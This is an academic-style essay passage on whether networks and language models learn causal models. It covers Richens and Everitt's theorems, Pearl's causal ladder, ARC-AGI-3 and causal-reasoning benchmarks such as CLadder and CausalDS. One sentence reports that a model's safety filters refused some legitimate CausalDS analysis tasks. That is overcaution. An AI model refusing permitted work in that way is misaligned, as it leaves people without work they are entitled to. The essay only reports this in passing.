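Freeborn uses orbits, Othello and modular addition to support the hypothesis that networks' understanding is usually real but fractured. The fractures take five forms:

- The quantities inside the network do not match the natural variables of the target.
- The network combines many local rules instead of applying a few general ones.
- A small change in the input can carry it across an internal boundary and change the output sharply.
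- The network relies on regularities that hold only in its training data.
- The network mixes the underlying factors together, so that nobody can separate them and use them again elsewhere.

Freeborn expects networks to learn a patchwork of local rules rather than a general principle, because training rewards only accurate outputs. The patchwork is usually easier to find, and once it works well enough, nothing pushes the network to replace it.

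The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues fits the hypothesis well. It predicts orbits in unfamiliar solar systems, so it has learned something real, but this did not carry over to forces. Freeborn also cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models did ordinary arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by memorising the answers or following the general rule.

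The mismatch of variables is less convincing. Freeborn counts "mine" and "theirs" in Othello as a mild case, because we usually describe the discs as black and white. But the rules treat the two colours alike, and whether a move is legal depends on whose discs it traps, so the network's variables may suit the game better than ours. Sines and cosines are also a natural way to describe numbers that go round in a circle, and the Keplerian network of Liu and colleagues encodes the same measurements of an ellipse that astronomers use. The variables in these cases were unfamiliar at most, and researchers could recognise them once they knew where to look.

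Modular addition is the clearest exception to the patchwork. After the jump, the network used the same algorithm for 3 + 4 and 110 + 5, so a correct answer to the first became evidence that it would get the second right. Freeborn accepts this and suggests that we should expect such cases only when training pushes the network towards simplicity and the target has a simple regularity that the network can represent.

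The orbit experiments suggest that these conditions are not enough to make a network learn the hoped-for law. Vafa and colleagues also used weight decay, and Newton's law is very simple. But an ellipse is simple too, so a preference for simplicity does not determine which of the two a network will learn. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, that depended on the number of past positions the network was given.

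Freeborn's own experiment with Mars supports the same conclusion. One version of the system used Tycho Brahe's observations to fit Mars's position in the sky as a function of the date. It reproduced the observations but contained no orbit. The other version could only adjust the parameters of an ellipse. It found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. The second version did much better because Freeborn had already built an elliptical orbit into it.

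The hypothesis is hard to refute because it is about what networks usually do and allows exceptions. A few examples can show that both fragmented and unified solutions exist, but not how common each is. These tasks also have short, exact rules that researchers knew in advance. We should expect unified solutions to be rarer, and much harder to recognise, in a field such as medicine, where nobody can write the rules down.

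## Whether adapting to change requires a causal model

Liu and colleagues speculated that only a network that has learned the mechanism behind its data can handle entirely new situations. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this idea. If an agent makes good decisions after each of a large set of changes to its environment, one can derive an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's behaviour, whatever its design or training.

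### Regret and the set of changes

An agent here is anything that makes a decision based on the information it has, such as a classifier that picks a label or a doctor who sorts patients by risk. The payoff depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The agent's regret, δ, is the gap between its expected payoff and the highest expected payoff possible with the same information.

The changes are local interventions, a kind of distribution shift. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's value. It can fix the value, as do(X=x) does, or raise it by 2, or turn every "yes" into "no". The changes also include mixtures, in which one of several interventions is selected at random. The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies, but it can't retrain under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves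 to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To assess them well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases affect the symptoms.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff. Forecasting a storm meets this condition and treating a patient does not, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result also holds without it.
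- No single policy is best however the environment's variables are distributed. Otherwise the agent could use that policy everywhere and learn nothing.
- The variables include every common cause of the others, and each takes finitely many values. The agent need not see them all.

Suppose an observer knows the payoffs and sees what an agent with zero regret does under every shift in the set. For almost all environments, the observer can then work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff, including those hidden from the agent. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these shifts.

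### Two coins and a bet

The coins X and Y, which agree in 90% of tosses, show how an observer can infer a probability from an agent's choices. The agent guesses Y without seeing either coin, and scores 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Let p be P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), which is 0.9 in the forward model, where Y copies X, and 0.5 in the backward and hidden-coin models.

If we set X to 1 and the agent guesses that Y is 1, we learn only that p is probably at least 0.5. To find p itself, we use a mixture. With probability q, we set X to 1 and leave Y alone. Otherwise, we set X to 1 and Y to 0. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. Y is then 1 with probability qp, so the agent should guess 1 if qp is more than ½. As we raise q from zero, an agent without regret switches its guess from 0 to 1 at

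q = 1 / (2p)

A switch at q = 0.556 therefore means p is 0.9. If p were 0.5, the agent would have no reason to guess 1 even at q = 1. We can find P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) in a similar way, and if it differs from p, X affects Y.

Now suppose the agent may have a regret of up to 0.05. The expected payoffs of its two guesses differ by |2qp − 1|, so it may choose either one when this difference is 0.05 or less. If the agent switches at q = 0.556, we can now infer only that p is between 0.855 and 0.945. If X had a very weak effect, such as raising the chance of Y = 1 from 0.48 to 0.52, the agent could ignore X and we would never discover the link.

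We also can't tell from the bets on Y whether Y affects X, because X matters to this agent only if it influences Y. To distinguish the backward model from the hidden-coin model, we would need an agent whose payoff also depended on X.

This is all consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. An agent that has only records of past tosses can't know when to switch, so it could have low regret across these shifts only by luck. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to adapt to new conditions can involve a hidden problem of causal discovery.

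### How many shifts are enough

An agent that adapts to only a few shifts may need no causal knowledge. Suppose the agent sees X before it guesses Y, and the only shift is that somebody sets X to 0 or 1. In all three models, the agent can do no better than always guessing that Y equals X. This guess is right 90% of the time in the forward model, and no guess can do better than 50% in the other two.

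But suppose the change is that somebody turns X over as soon as it lands. In the forward model, Y copies X after the turn, so the agent should still guess that Y equals X. In the backward model, Y lands first and X copies it before the turn, so the agent should guess that Y differs from X. An agent that gets this right must have some information about the direction of the arrow.

The theorem's full set of shifts covers every mixture of local interventions on every variable that affects the payoff. In medicine, nobody could list all those variables, let alone test a system under all the shifts. Google DeepMind's hurricane model remained accurate in a year with a strong El Niño, but that was only one of the many ways the weather could change.

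Richens and Everitt expect an agent that adapts to fewer shifts to have less complete causal knowledge. This seems right, but how much less complete depends on which shifts the agent adapts to. Success after a single shift is weak evidence of a causal model, since a simple rule may work just as well, as one did when somebody set X.

### Many goals in one environment

Agents may also need a model when their environment stays the same but people keep giving them new goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. Each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.

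Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and the door closes again before the next press. We tell an agent to press the button 100 times and to choose in advance whether to aim for the door opening more than k times or at most k times. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards, so we can infer from its choices that the probability is about 0.3.

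The theorem gives a limit on the error. If P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where δ now means the agent's failure rate, so that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Take an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one, on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. Its choices still reveal a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. Even a rather unreliable agent must contain a good model if its goals are long enough.

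Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Suppose an agent has two buttons and its goal is for a door to be open right after the next press. A perfect agent picks the button more likely to open the door, but it would make the same choice whether that button worked 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't infer useful bounds on the transition probabilities from such an agent. The agent need not have learned how its actions change the world, beyond which one is best for the next step.

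Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new conditions. Suppose a switch makes two lamps light up together because one lamp triggers the other. To achieve any goal about the lamps, an agent only needs to know what the switch does to both. It needs to know which lamp triggers the other only if somebody might disconnect one of them.

### Containing a model and using it

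In the coin example, the observer does the calculation. The agent might store only the rule "guess 1 if q is above 0.556". The threshold 0.556 carries the same information as the probability 0.9, but the agent may be unable to use it for anything else. If we set X to 1 and ask for a bet on whether the coins agree, someone with the forward model would know that they agree with probability 0.9, but an agent with only the rule might have no answer.

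Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, but they don't claim that the agent plans with that model, and they make no claim about what the agent "knows". Freeborn's fourth criterion requires a system to use its model to derive the property in question, so the theorems alone don't establish understanding in his sense. The theorems also don't strictly show that the agent learned the model, since a designer could have written the right policies into the agent.

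Richens and Everitt present their theorem under the heading "No competence without understanding". They define understanding as having learned a causal model of the system, so the slogan is much less ambitious than it sounds. The theorem also applies only to competence across a very wide range of changes. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins very well, but the theorem does not imply that it contains a causal model of folding.

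Pearl has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning, while some of his critics point to systems that adapt to many tasks without being given a causal model. The theorems partly support both sides. Pearl is right that very robust agents need causal information, and no inductive bias can remove that need. But the theorems hold for any architecture, so they give no reason to think that people must build in the causal model or that a deep network could not learn one. The network would still have to get the causal information from somewhere, possibly from its own actions.

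### What an agent learns by acting

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, observes the results and receives a reward based on how well it does. If it chooses some actions at random, nothing in the environment can be a common cause of those actions and their results. Random exploration therefore works like random assignment in a medical trial, and would soon let the agent learn whether p is 0.9 or 0.5.

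In an interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl accepted that reinforcement learning takes machines beyond association, but not all the way to the second level of his ladder. He put it at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But according to Pearl, it can't infer anything from this about a third move it hasn't tried, or work out what will happen if it combines two actions it has only tried separately.

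He is right that separate trials don't establish what a combination will do. Two drugs may each help a patient but be dangerous together. A causal graph with arrows from both drugs to recovery wouldn't settle it either, because the arrows don't specify how the effects combine. The simple baseline in the gene experiments added the separate effects together, which often worked. Networks also estimate the effects of untried actions from those of similar ones. These estimates can be wrong, but it is too strong to say that such a system can infer nothing.

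### Mistaking a choice for evidence

Acting produces useful data only if the agent interprets its own actions correctly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a system trained to imitate an expert can go wrong. In the example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model that is trained on recordings of the expert, but doesn't know where the prize is, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

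When the model has to choose, it picks box 1 at random and then treats that choice as if the expert had made it. Since the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is inside, the model assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there, although the correct probability is still ½. It would have made the same error if it had picked box 2.

The location of the prize is a confounder in the recordings, because it determines both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. The model's own choice has no such cause, so the model should treat it as an intervention:

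P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½, whereas P(prize | box 1) = 1

Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can't learn from its actions, only from their effects. To apply this rule, the agent has to know the causal structure. For example, if someone put the prize in whichever box the agent had chosen, the choice would be good evidence of where the prize was. The problem also disappears if the agent can see everything the expert saw.

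### Learning to experiment from recordings

Recordings of experts can also teach a system how to find out what causes what. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert who faced a new causal graph with five variables, A to E, in every episode. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn to see what it affected, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention.

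In the training recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then tested the agent on graphs where D was the strongest influence on E. The agent carried out its own experiments, discovered the link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever action had worked best so far. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, it learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations missing from its training.

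The agent avoided the mistake with the boxes because the expert had no information that the agent lacked. Neither knew the graph at the start, and both learned about it from the same experiments.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. They gave it four worked examples in which only two of these properties ever mattered, followed by a new case that depended on the third. It could solve the new case only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

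They see these results as a qualification of Pearl's claim that a system which only fits observed data stays on the level of association. The training was passive, but the recordings contained interventions, and experimental results are still interventional data when somebody only reads about them. This answers the broad version of the claim well. Pearl's distinction between the levels still holds, because the agent had to intervene during the test to discover each new graph. The graphs were also small and had no loops, and the expert in the recordings already knew how to experiment.

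### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a collection of puzzle games that test, on a larger scale, whether AI systems can discover rules by acting. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. Human testers can solve all the games. The official scores come from private games that differ from the public ones. The designers checked that random play almost never wins levels after the introductory one.

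If a good human player completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. The measure therefore penalises systems that try everything instead of working out the rules.

In March 2026, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*) and 70.3% on the standard one (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

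The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect on GPT-5.6. Remembering past experiments is a legitimate part of learning from them, so the adapted score is fair, but it measures the model together with its memory system. An AI that completed every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would also score about 70%, so a score of 70.3% doesn't mean that the model failed three games in ten.

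These results are strong evidence that an AI system can learn what its actions do in an unfamiliar environment and use this knowledge to reach a goal many steps away. In this case, the system's model of the environment is also partly explicit. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of a game in a symbolic shorthand and used it to plan. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the system builds such models, and says the key question is how robust this ability is.

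Writing the model down can help a great deal. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a system that has a language model write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and correct the program when the two differ. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this system and 13.3% without it. But the public games are easier than the private ones, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not accept scores on them as a measure of general progress.

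The games do not directly test Richens and Everitt's theorem. The theorem concerns agents that must decide well after a change without new training data, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 can explore each new game before it has to succeed. A high score shows that a system can learn a causal model when experiments are easy to run, though it may also reflect practice on similar games.

Causes are also unusually easy to find in these games. Nothing moves between the player's turns, so whatever changes on the screen follows from the player's action. Many games have an undo button, which lets the player see what a different move would have done. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud as they played, notes that players can work out many of the rules from local, directly visible changes. It suggests that future tests should include hidden states, delayed effects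 and causes that the player can't observe. Doctors already face all of these, and they can't undo a treatment to see what a different one would have done.

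## Causal knowledge learned from text

Doctors rarely have to discover a treatment's effects themselves, because other people have run trials and written down the results. Language models learn from the same kind of writing. They train by predicting the next piece of a text, which looks like fitting observational data, but the texts include reports of experiments and explanations of what would have happened under different conditions.

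### Pearl's revision

In September 2023 Pearl told Mackenzie that he had needed to reconsider his proof that observational studies can't answer causal questions. He said the ladder's restrictions no longer held for language models "because the data is text", and text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. A model can reproduce that information without data from the patients or experiments behind it.

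Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a story from *The Book of Why*. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire? Let S stand for the signal, A and B for the two shots and D for the death:

A := S, B := S, D := A or B

The prisoner died, so the captain must have given the signal. We then replace the equation for A with "no shot" and leave the others unchanged. The second rifleman still fires, and the prisoner still dies.

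ChatGPT first remarked on how dangerous it is to shoot people, then answered that the second rifleman *could* still have killed the prisoner. Once told that each rifleman always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough, it concluded that the prisoner would still have died, and correctly called this a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Pearl gave this answer an A+. The two added facts amount to the equations above, so ChatGPT then had a complete causal model to work from.

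Pearl cautioned, however, that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own into which it could fit new knowledge, so a user who asked about inoculations in a story with the same structure as the firing squad example would have to start from scratch. In such a story, a health warning might lead two clinics each to vaccinate the same child, when either dose is enough. Anyone who understands the firing squad example can see that the child would have been protected without the first clinic. Pearl offered no test of his claim in the interview, but it is easy to test.

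### More text, or more data

In a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl said that language models do not violate the ladder's restrictions, because their input already includes information from the higher levels. This is more exact than saying that the restrictions no longer hold. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what follows from observations alone, but a sentence such as "the drug halved deaths in the trial" gives the result of an intervention.

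Pearl still doubts that larger models will lead to human-level AI. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026), a January podcast interview, he said that some mathematical limits are "not crossable by scaling up". His example was hospital data on the effects of treatments. According to Pearl, language models summarise what doctors wrote after interpreting such data with models of the disease they already had, rather than discovering from the data how the disease works. He suggested a test to The Peterman Post in which a system would receive raw patient data and run experiments, without access to articles on the internet, to see whether it could do science.

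Pearl is right that more records of the same kind would not help a language model, but they would not help a statistician either. A fair test therefore has to include the experiments. Language models have already learned rules by experimenting in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, though experiments are easy in those games. A system could also combine records with text, taking the recovery rates from the hospital's table and learning from a medical textbook that doctors assess severity before they prescribe.

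### Recall, calculation and discovery

A correct answer to a causal question can come from at least three different abilities:

- Recall is repeating a causal fact that somebody has already established, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.
- Calculation is working out an effect from a causal model that the question states, as the adjustment formula does for the hospital.
- Discovery is inferring from new data what causes what.

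Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, judged that the models of the time could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like a combination of experts in many fields, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily. Much of the disagreement since then is about whether models can calculate answers, because a system that can only recall them cannot answer a question about a situation nobody has written about.

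### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that recall is all there is. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The text that language models train on contains many statements of causal facts.
2. A model can learn these statements as correlations between words, without learning anything from the things the words describe.
3. When a language model answers a causal question correctly, this is only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced its training error.
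4. Repeating a fact in this way is not causal understanding.
5. So language models can talk about causes, but they are not causal.

The first steps of Zečević and colleagues' argument explain how a model could get round the causal hierarchy theorem. One could infer that air gets colder with altitude from measurements in many towns and mountain ranges, with the help of some assumptions, or read it in an encyclopedia. They describe the encyclopedia as data from a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. Observing the meta model is enough to answer questions about interventions in the other one.

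The weak point is the word "only" in the third step. Zečević and colleagues present that step as a conjecture and accept that checking it fully would be nearly impossible, because it would require identifying where the causal facts in the training data came from. Their experiments instead measured how often models answered correctly. One set of 20 questions used chains of up to ten variables, such as "A causes B, and B causes C. Does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right. Another set included invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and GPT-4 answered every question in that set correctly after seeing a few worked examples.

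Nobody had written that quabs cause blaongs, so recalling a fact about them can't explain the answers. Zečević and colleagues reply that GPT-4 may have seen some of the questions in training, because an early version of the paper was online, and that a model that has just read worked examples may be copying their steps. The first reply could explain the perfect score on the chains. With the second, they concede a good deal, because a procedure that gives the right answer for any words is a simple form of calculation, wherever the model learned it.

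### A source of assumptions

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) gave a more favourable assessment. According to *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* (Wu and Yu, 2025), the best models correctly answered 97% of questions about which of two variables causes the other and 92% of counterfactual questions, and were 86% accurate at identifying the necessary and sufficient causes of an event.

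Two of the researchers, Emre Kıcıman and Amit Sharma, explained the last task to Llorens on the Microsoft podcast *AI Frontiers*. In their example, Alice catches a ball heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. Her catch was not necessary for the window's survival, because the wall would have stopped the ball, but it was sufficient, because it would have saved the window even if the wall had collapsed. Such stories are common in the research literature, so the team wrote new ones set in a laboratory, where somebody might drop a test tube. GPT-4 did about as well on them.

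The score of 97% is easier to misread because the model received only the names of the variables, with no measurements. It had to judge whether lung cancer causes smoking, for example, without any data on either. Kıcıman says these experiments tested whether the model could recall a fact and put it into the form the question required. They could not rule out that the model had memorised any particular fact.

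Recall of this kind is still useful because it can supply the causal graph, which the data alone can't. For example, a language model can draw an arrow from "severity" to treatment if severity is described as assessed on admission, or from treatment to severity if it is described as a complication recorded a week later. Wu and Yu therefore see language models and structural causal models as complementary, with the language model proposing or criticising a graph and the structural causal model being used to calculate what follows from it.

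Language models' causal judgements can match people's without being correct. Most people would probably say that Alice did not save the window, although her catch was sufficient. Wu and Yu expect language models to be good at predicting such intuitions because the models learn from what ordinary people write. In a set of physics questions, Zečević and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 made a common human mistake by answering that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. It gave the right answer when the prompt mentioned that this is "what most people say". GPT-4 gave the right answer without the hint.

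### Calculating from a stated model

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and collaborators released in 2023, tests calculation with questions generated by a program. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item has a causal graph, a query, a "causal engine" that computes the answer, and a template that puts the item into ordinary language. The queries cover all three levels of the ladder, and every answer is yes or no. An item about the invented hospital would state that severity affects treatment and recovery and that treatment affects recovery. It would then list the four recovery rates and the share of severe cases, and ask whether treating patients makes recovery more likely. The answer is yes, because the adjustment formula gives a recovery probability of 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without.

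In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) reran the program to generate 9,866 new questions and gave them to older and newer models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some models can answer with or without these steps.

| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | – |
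| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

CLadder also has questions that use nonsense words in place of familiar nouns, and questions whose causal relations contradict common sense. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on the first kind and 95.2% on the second, about the same as on ordinary questions. A model that only recalled causal facts should have done much worse on both.

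Clarke and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the models reason about causes. CLadder items have been online since 2023, so they suspect that the models have learned patterns that the program leaves in its questions. In questions about average effects, for instance, comparing the first two numbers is nearly always enough. If the hospital item began with the rates for mild patients, 0.80 untreated and 0.90 treated, anyone could answer "yes" without looking at the graph or the severe cases. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, got 87% right after training on surface features such as the order of the numbers and the presence of words like "increase".

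The researchers then removed parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing numbers needed for the calculation lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always got one question right, but almost always got it wrong once they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

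The result from deleting the word is strong evidence of fragility. The result from removing numbers is weaker evidence than Clarke and colleagues suggest, because a good reasoner should also beat chance without them. If a question asks whether the second of two rates is higher, and only the first is shown, at 0.9, then "no" is the better guess. If all rates between 0 and 1 were equally likely, guessing this way across many such questions would be right 75% of the time. Even with all the numbers gone, a model can often guess the direction of an effect from the story, which takes causal knowledge but no calculation.

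The table also contains some evidence against their explanation. GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher on the same questions when it could reason before answering. Any patterns it had learned from old CLadder items were available either way, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual questions with abstract names. GPT-3.5 scored 48.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1% with reasoning, where chance is 50%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder does not carry over. But it is odd that models so far apart in ability all score close to 50%. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and a problem with the format or the test's conventions could produce the same result.

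### From correlations to causes

A question can also give the correlations and require the model to work out the causal graph. Corr2Cause, from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), contains questions of this kind with two to six variables. A program lists every distinct causal graph and works out which variables each graph makes independent, either outright or when others are held fixed. It then groups the graphs that imply the same independencies, because tests of independence on observational data could not tell them apart. A causal claim counts as valid if it is true of every graph in the group.

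A typical item says that there are three variables and no hidden ones, that A correlates with C and B correlates with C, but that A and B are independent. Does it follow that A directly causes C? It does. If C caused both A and B, or passed an influence from one to the other, A and B would correlate. Only one graph remains, A → C ← B. Now suppose instead that A and B do correlate, but become independent once we hold C fixed. Three graphs fit:

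A → C → B, A ← C ← B, A ← C → B

A causes C in only one of them, so the claim is invalid.

Fewer than one claim in five is valid, so a model could get about 85% right by always answering "invalid". Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the valid claims and rarely accepts an invalid one. Random guessing scored 20.4, GPT-4 scored 29.1, and the best of the 17 models they tried scored 33.4.

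Training on Corr2Cause itself greatly raised the scores, but the gains were brittle. A version of the language model RoBERTa reached 94.7, but its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Renaming the variables doesn't change what causes what, so the model failed a simple case of Freeborn's stability test.

Later work focuses more on reasoning. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) makes the same point about new names and studies models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) argues that a model can do better if the prompt makes it follow a discovery procedure step by step. Such a procedure starts with a line between every pair of variables, deletes the lines between variables that are independent, and then determines the direction of as many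 of the remaining lines as it can.

Even a perfect score would not amount to causal discovery in the full sense, because the items state which variables are independent, whereas a scientist has to estimate this from a limited sample. The items also rule out hidden common causes, which a scientist can seldom do. They are therefore exercises in logic, though few people could do them without training.

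### Invented worlds with real tables

A newer test, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), combines a causal story with raw data. It generates a structural causal model, produces a table of data from it, and has a language model write a story that matches the causal graph. The system under test can write and run programs to analyse the table, but has no internet access. If the graph and the data do not determine the answer, the correct response is to abstain.

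In one of these worlds, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has recorded it. Permeability is therefore a hidden confounder, like unrecorded severity in the hospital example, and adjusting for the recorded variables can't isolate the effect of irrigation.

On a 100-task exam, GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the pass-or-fail items right, including those where it should abstain. GPT-5.5 got 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%. Claude Fable 5.1 got 69%, partly because its provider's safety filters refused some tasks. There were only about 34 pass-or-fail items, but each model took the exam three times, and GPT-6 Astra passed 94% of them all three times. It also had the best overall score with the numerical tasks included. In a separate check, Leban and colleagues changed only the story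 and the variable names, and the results stayed stable.

This is better evidence of calculation than CLadder provides, because a system can't get an accurate estimate from the wording of a question. It also partly meets Pearl's test, since the tables are raw data that no doctor or economist has interpreted. But the story states what affects what, so the system is given the causal graph, as are the neural causal models of Xia and colleagues.

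### Learning causes from other people

The other contested step in Zečević and colleagues' argument is that repeating what one has read is not understanding. They suggest that learning from measurements of altitude and temperature is what we mean by understanding, and that reading the encyclopedia article involves no such learning.

Taken literally, this would mean that people understand very little. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never looked at the data. In 2023, Pearl himself compared language models to pupils whose teachers can't experiment and were taught by others who learned from books. He thought one can learn a lot about causes this way, but that people, unlike language models, are born with a template for causal knowledge and fit what they read into it.

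Strevens's account of understanding, described earlier, requires a person to grasp a correct explanation. Hills's account also requires them to be able to use it in similar cases. Neither requires the learner to have collected the evidence.

By these standards, a model that could only recite causal facts would not understand them. Pearl told The Peterman Post that a system which faked its answers to causal questions by reciting them from memory would need a memory that grows super-exponentially with the number of variables. If we fix the order in which six variables can affect one another, there are 15 possible arrows and 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible graphs. With ten variables there are 45 possible arrows and about 3.5 × 10¹³ graphs, before we assign any probabilities. Pearl argued that faking is so hard that a system which managed it would have the real ability.

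Pearl objects that language models avoid this difficulty by copying answers from people. That was a reasonable suspicion about the firing squad example, which had been published, but copying does not explain success on newly generated worlds, whose answers nobody has written down. Current models can apply causal reasoning to new stories, so Pearl's 2023 caveat no longer holds as he stated it. However, the deleted word in "hard-working" suggests that they do not always do so reliably.

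Wu and Yu still distinguish between showing a causal ability and having one, and compare language models to the person in Searle's Chinese Room. They also leave open the possibility that causal inference is itself a very abstract kind of pattern recognition, in which case the distinction would matter much less. Experiments like those on Othello-GPT could help show whether a model has the ability. Researchers would look for the story's causal graph inside the model, reverse one of the graph's arrows, and check whether the model's answers change accordingly.

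Learning from testimony has disadvantages for people as well as models. Zečević and colleagues point out that a model that learns from text will learn false statements along with true ones. A reader can compare sources, but if they all repeat the same mistake, only new evidence will reveal it. A new doctor who reads in the hospital's handbook that the treatment helps both severe and mild patients can work out what would happen if everyone received it, and can explain why treated patients do worse in the records. If the handbook is wrong, the doctor will reason just as well but reach a false conclusion, and it may take a trial to reveal the error.

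## Training on relations that hold across environments

A trial can show that the hospital's handbook is wrong, and so can comparing hospitals whose doctors prescribe differently. If recovery works the same way everywhere, a prediction based on its direct causes should hold in every hospital, while one based on a mere correlation may fail in some. Several methods therefore take data from different environments, such as hospitals, countries or years, look for relations that hold in all of them, and make the model rely on those.

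### What a second hospital reveals

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a property of structural causal models. If a change of environment alters other variables but not the equation for Y, the variable we want to predict, then Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment.

A second invented hospital has the same mix of patients as the first, but a coin toss decides who gets the treatment there. Each combination of severity and treatment has the same recovery rate in both hospitals. But the overall recovery rate for treated patients is 0.58 in the first hospital and 0.70 in the second, and for severe patients it is 0.48 and 0.45. Predictions of recovery are therefore stable across the two hospitals only when they use both severity and treatment.

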